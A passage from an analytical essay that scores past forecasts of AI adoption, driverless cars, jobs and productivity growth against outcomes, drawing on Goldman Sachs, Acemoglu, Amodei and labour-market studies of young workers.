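| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2022: users in ChatGPT's first week | At most 100,000 | 1 million in five days | Late, by a factor of at least 10 |
| OpenAI: a billion ChatGPT users | End of 2025 | July 2026 | Early, by seven months |
| American firms, February 2024: share using AI by autumn | 6.6% | 5.7% | Early, by 0.9 points |
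| American firms, May 2026: share using AI by November | At most 23% | 25.0% | Late, by at least 2 points |
| Car and technology executives, by 2017: self-driving cars | 18 dates up to 2025 | None met, on Brooks's test | Early, by up to seven years so far |
| Musk, October 2025: Tesla taxis in Austin by December | 500 | At most about 60 | Early, by a factor of at least 8 |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in a major city | 2032 or later | 2024 | Late, by at least eight years |
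| Brooks, January 2026: cities with Waymo by December | 10 | 13 or 14 by September | Late, by at least three cities |

Half of these forecasts ran late, and each of the three subjects has errors in both directions. That rules out the strict target view, under which every forecast of use should run early. The strict ability view does little better, because it can't explain why OpenAI was early about its chatbot or Brooks was late about cars.

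The table isn't a fair sample, so the even split isn't meaningful in itself. The sizes of the errors are also hard to compare, since some are in years and others are in users or percentage points. The two largest errors in years both come from forecasts made at least eight years ago, which had more time to go wrong.

The driverless car forecasts are the best support so far for the forecaster view. Executives with cars to sell made forecasts that were too early, and a professional sceptic made forecasts that were too late, although they were all forecasting much the same technology at almost the same time. Forecasts differed much less between professions in the surveys described earlier, which asked everyone the same questions. People who choose to make public forecasts about driverless cars may hold stronger opinions than people who fill in surveys.

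### How easily people can get the product

ChatGPT and Waymo need different abilities, and they also differ in what it takes to reach new users. Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT for free on the day it launched, without a licence or new equipment. Waymo needs cars, depots, cleaners, remote staff and a regulator's permission before it can serve a new neighbourhood. It had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, and California did not approve its expansion to 18 counties until August 2026.

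The same difference appears with earlier technologies. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to supply 78% of capacity, while the share of adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% in five years. ChatGPT spread quickly even for a digital product, reaching a billion weekly users in less than four years, while Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users.

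Forecasters who make too little allowance for distribution will predict dates that are too late for websites and too early for machines, whatever abilities the two require. Under the ability view, the same errors would occur because text is easier for AI than driving. Text is also easier to distribute, so two cases in which ease for AI and ease of distribution don't go together can help to separate the explanations.

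Tesla had an unusually easy way to distribute driverless cars. According to Brooks, many of its customers had already paid for software that was supposed to let their cars work as taxis, so in principle an update could have turned those cars into a fleet. But at the end of 2025, a Tesla employee still rode in the front seat of the company's Austin taxis whenever they carried paying passengers. Tesla also seemed unable to get permits in other cities, but a permit would not have removed the need for that employee. The cars' inability to operate without an employee on board explains the early forecast better than distribution does.

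Distribution hardly varies between industries, because a building firm can open the same website as a software company. Yet in the winter of 2023–24, 18.1% of firms in the information sector used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 1.4% in construction. Firms that didn't plan to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. Forecasting errors, like use, varied greatly between industries. TechInformed reports that firms in finance and in professional services, which work mostly with text and numbers, underestimated how much their use of AI would grow between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. The ability view predicts this, but Goldschlag puts the standard errors for individual sectors at one to three points, about as large as the growth those two sectors had expected.

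## Forecasts of jobs and economic growth

A firm can use AI and still employ the same people and sell the same amount, so forecasts of jobs and growth depend on more steps than forecasts of AI use. They also cover longer periods, which makes most of them hard to check.

Four well-known examples show the range of these forecasts. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how many American jobs computers might be able to do. In March 2023 Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller figure than theirs in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Amodei gave his warning about office jobs in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

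| Forecast | Claim | Horizon | Can we score it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation | Unspecified, perhaps 10 to 20 years | Not as a forecast of job losses |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | AI could add just under 1.5 points a year to growth in output per hour | Ten years, starting when about half of firms use AI | No |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in all | Ten years, to about 2034 | No |
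| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years, to May 2030 | Only in part |

Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined. Of the four claims, only Acemoglu's is about what will happen rather than what could happen.

### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, given the best equipment and enough data. A program then learned which features separated the two groups, such as how much negotiation or finger dexterity the work needs, and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 0.7, but many people read it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish.

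Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their 2013 study "wasn't even a prediction", because it estimated what was technically possible, not the pace of automation. But in 2013 they had suggested a horizon of a decade or two, described the probabilities as a rough timeline, and called most transport and office-support workers likely to be replaced in a first wave, so readers had some reason to take the study for a forecast.

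A job at risk is lost only if the technology works, firms find it worth buying, and demand does not grow enough to keep the workers busy. Osborne and Frey give the example of farming, which employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Someone who declared 40% of jobs at risk in 1900 would have been right about the farms but badly wrong if they meant it as a forecast of unemployment, because the change took most of a century and people found other work.

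The share of jobs at risk also depends heavily on the cutoff researchers choose. A study from the University of Mannheim put the share at 9%, and one from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put it at 14%. The OECD study used data on individual workers, so two people with the same job title could face different risks. It counted only jobs with a risk above 70%. The study put another 32% of jobs at between 50% and 70% risk, so a 50% cutoff would have raised its figure to 46%.

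One way to test the probabilities is to check whether occupations given high probabilities shrank more than the others. *Behind the headline number* compares the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 and advises against relying on the probabilities. It is especially critical of the subjective labels used to train the program.

Goldman Sachs' best-known figure is easy to misread in the same way. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that generative AI could expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" to automation. If AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as the equivalent of one full-time job, even though AI could not replace any of the four people. For the United States, they assumed that AI would replace about 7% of workers and assist 63%, and that most of those replaced would find other work.

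### Two estimates of AI's effect on productivity

Hatzius and colleagues used job descriptions to estimate how much work AI could do. They judged that it could help with 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to a medium level of difficulty, and concluded that it could do about a quarter of American work. They added up the labour saved, the gains of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers in new jobs. Output per hour had been growing at about 1.5% a year, so an extra 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years would leave it about 16% higher than otherwise.

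The Goldman Sachs economists gave a range of 0.3 to 3 points, depending mainly on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, how many jobs it replaces and how quickly firms adopt it. They thought AI's effects were too uncertain to include in the bank's main economic forecasts, so the 1.5-point figure was not the bank's forecast.

Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI, and that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that AI cuts the cost of each automated task by about 14%. Multiplying the three percentages gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.66%. He puts the effect on total output at around 1%, compared with Goldman Sachs' forecast of a 16% gain in output per hour.

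Most of the gap between the Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu forecasts comes from their assumptions about adoption and the gains at each firm. Goldman Sachs assumed that the effects would arrive in full over a decade, and that workers helped by AI would improve as fast as those at early adopters, where studies had found gains of 2 to 3 percentage points a year. Those firms may have been growing faster anyway, which would make its forecast too high. Acemoglu's estimate is based on the models and prices of the early 2020s. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so his estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

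In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a critic objects that Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years. If many gains come in years 10 to 15, the critic writes, the paper is misleading even if it is literally defensible. AI now produces important results in mathematics, but even these would take years to affect economic output, so the exclusion may be harmless for a forecast that ends in 2034. Anyone who uses Acemoglu's figure to judge AI's long-run importance is misreading it, much as others misread the 47%.

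It isn't clear when Goldman Sachs' ten-year forecast period begins. On the Census Bureau's measure, 25.0% of American firms used AI in November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. At that pace, half of them will use it by about the start of 2030, which would begin the period, and it will end in about 2040. But Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries already used AI, and on that measure the period has already begun.

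A later Goldman Sachs forecast is easier to check. In it, the bank expects AI to have a measurable effect on US output from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034, about a quarter of the original figure.

### Amodei's warning and American unemployment

The earliest date in Amodei's warning, May 2026, has passed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that US unemployment was 4.2% in June, a level the Federal Reserve regards as full employment. The one-year version of the warning was therefore too early, but the five-year version can still come true.

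Amodei has also changed what he says about AI's effect on jobs. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them far more productive. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. These positions imply very different levels of unemployment, so anyone grading his forecasts in 2030 will have to decide which one to grade.

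His colleague Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is more cautious. In July he wrote that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market, and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. He found that unemployment had not worsened for people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with everyone else. McCrory works for the company that sells Claude, but his finding contradicts its chief executive.

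Both men could still be right, because McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027 and Amodei's in 2030. For that to happen, unemployment would have to rise by almost six percentage points in less than three years. Such a rise is possible, since unemployment rose by five points in under two years after the end of 2007, but a financial crisis caused that increase.

Amodei told Axios that another "very possible" future combined 20% unemployment with economic growth of 10% a year. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), output grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.5% in the second.

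### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence for the first half of Amodei's warning is about early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

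They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed fifths is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). More than a third of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the more exposed ones.

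Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. That may be how both Brynjolfsson and McCrory can be right. Statisticians usually count unemployed people under their last occupation, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't raise the unemployment rate for programmers.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before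 ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

If the gap keeps widening by four points a year, it would be about 35% by May 2030. If AI caused all of it, that would be a very large effect on young people, but still less than the half that Amodei said could disappear.

Evidence from other countries is weaker or mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This closely resembles the American result. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and few firms use AI heavily.

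A Statistics Canada study of November 2026 found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew regardless of a job's exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* traces much of the decline to jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker, where vacancies fell more sharply than elsewhere. AI is an unlikely cause there, since language models can't stock shelves.

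The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work, while job losses in those occupations have not risen relative to others. The pattern matches the American one, but the Bank measures it from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

### Why measured effects may lag

Computers spread widely before they eventually raised measured productivity growth. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists came to call the productivity paradox. Hatzius and colleagues calculate that the booms from electric motors and personal computers both began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of firms had adopted it, and that each added around 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. These are only two cases, but they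 suggest that four years after ChatGPT is too early to expect a boom.

One explanation for the delay is that firms have to reorganise first, as factory owners did with electric power. Goldman Sachs expects this to take heavy investment in equipment, software and skills. Statisticians count a new computer as investment, but not most of the hours that staff spend redesigning a process around it. As a result, measured productivity first dips and then climbs, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve.

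Suppose a firm has 100 workers and assigns ten of them to redesign its processes for two years.

| Period | Workers making products | Workers redesigning | Output sold | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Year 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, although the ten workers are producing something valuable that nobody sells. It then jumps by 28%, which overstates that year's improvement because the firm had already paid for it.

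The J-curve can explain only a limited amount of missing growth. If firms spend a steady 3% of output on unrecorded reorganisation, the statistics understate the level of output but measure its growth correctly. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, the unrecorded spending has to rise each year by about 1% of output, which is more than $300 billion in the United States. Firms may be doing some of this, but there is little sign of it on that scale. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey made little use of AI and mostly saw no effect from it.

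Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, carried out between February and April. Two thirds of the firms used generative AI, and 31% of those users said they had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, so their forecast can be checked in 2029.

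### What growth figures leave out

Official statistics also miss part of the money that AI already earns. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), US GDP leaves out most of the value added by Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. Nvidia pays foreign contractors to make the chips and sells them abroad to companies that build servers, which then sell the servers to American data centres.

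Epoch AI gives an example with invented prices. Making a chip costs $10,000, Nvidia sells it for $40,000, and an American data centre buys it inside a server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the United States. The statistics record $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, for a net of zero. They should also record a $30,000 export, but the chip never crossed the American border on its way to the server maker, and nobody paid Nvidia separately for the design. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, told Epoch AI that customs documents do not capture such sales.

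Epoch AI uses Nvidia's operating income in the United States as a stand-in for the missing value, and estimates that official figures have understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 would then have been about 1.8% instead of 1.5%. The gap could approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, but only if Nvidia's income keeps up its extraordinary exponential growth until then. An alternative measure of output, based on incomes, includes Nvidia's profits, but it has other errors and was 0.9% lower than the usual measure in early 2026.

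The correction matters when scoring a growth forecast as small as Acemoglu's. He predicts 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year, so an error of 0.3 points is more than four times the annual effect. Official growth figures could show that his forecast was far too low, but could not confirm that it was right. The same error would make no difference to a forecast of 10% growth.

We also can't tell from Nvidia's missing income whether AI makes other firms more productive, because that income comes from selling chips, and firms can buy chips for years before their own output rises. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ for a similar reason. Epoch AI cites a J.P. Morgan report that AI-related investment added a full percentage point to annualised growth in the second quarter of 2025, and a report from the consultancy EY that found a modest contribution after subtracting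 imports. Goldman Sachs' forecast of a measurable effect from 2027 could therefore be too late if investment counts, and correct or too early if only the gains from using AI count.

### Have economic forecasts run early?

Economic forecasts as a whole have not run early. The clear failures are forecasts of large job losses by dates that have passed, such as the fall in radiologists' employment that Hinton's advice implied and the one-year version of Amodei's warning. Some other forecasts seem to have failed only because readers took "at risk" to mean "will disappear".

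AI investment grew faster than forecast. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs wrote that if it grew as fast as software investment had in the 1990s, it could approach 1% of US output by 2030. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, American investment in computing equipment had reached about $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level. The increase is roughly $260 billion, or about 0.8% of output, and excludes buildings and software. Not all of the equipment is for AI, but total AI investment is probably already close to the level that Goldman Sachs thought possible by 2030.

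Investment in AI and the revenue of AI companies have both exceeded expectations, but AI's effect on total employment and economic growth is still too small to see clearly. This doesn't yet show that the moderate forecasts were early, because those that Karger and colleagues collected only start to come due in 2030. If the gap for young workers keeps widening, the most cautious forecasts of AI's effect on jobs may turn out to be late.
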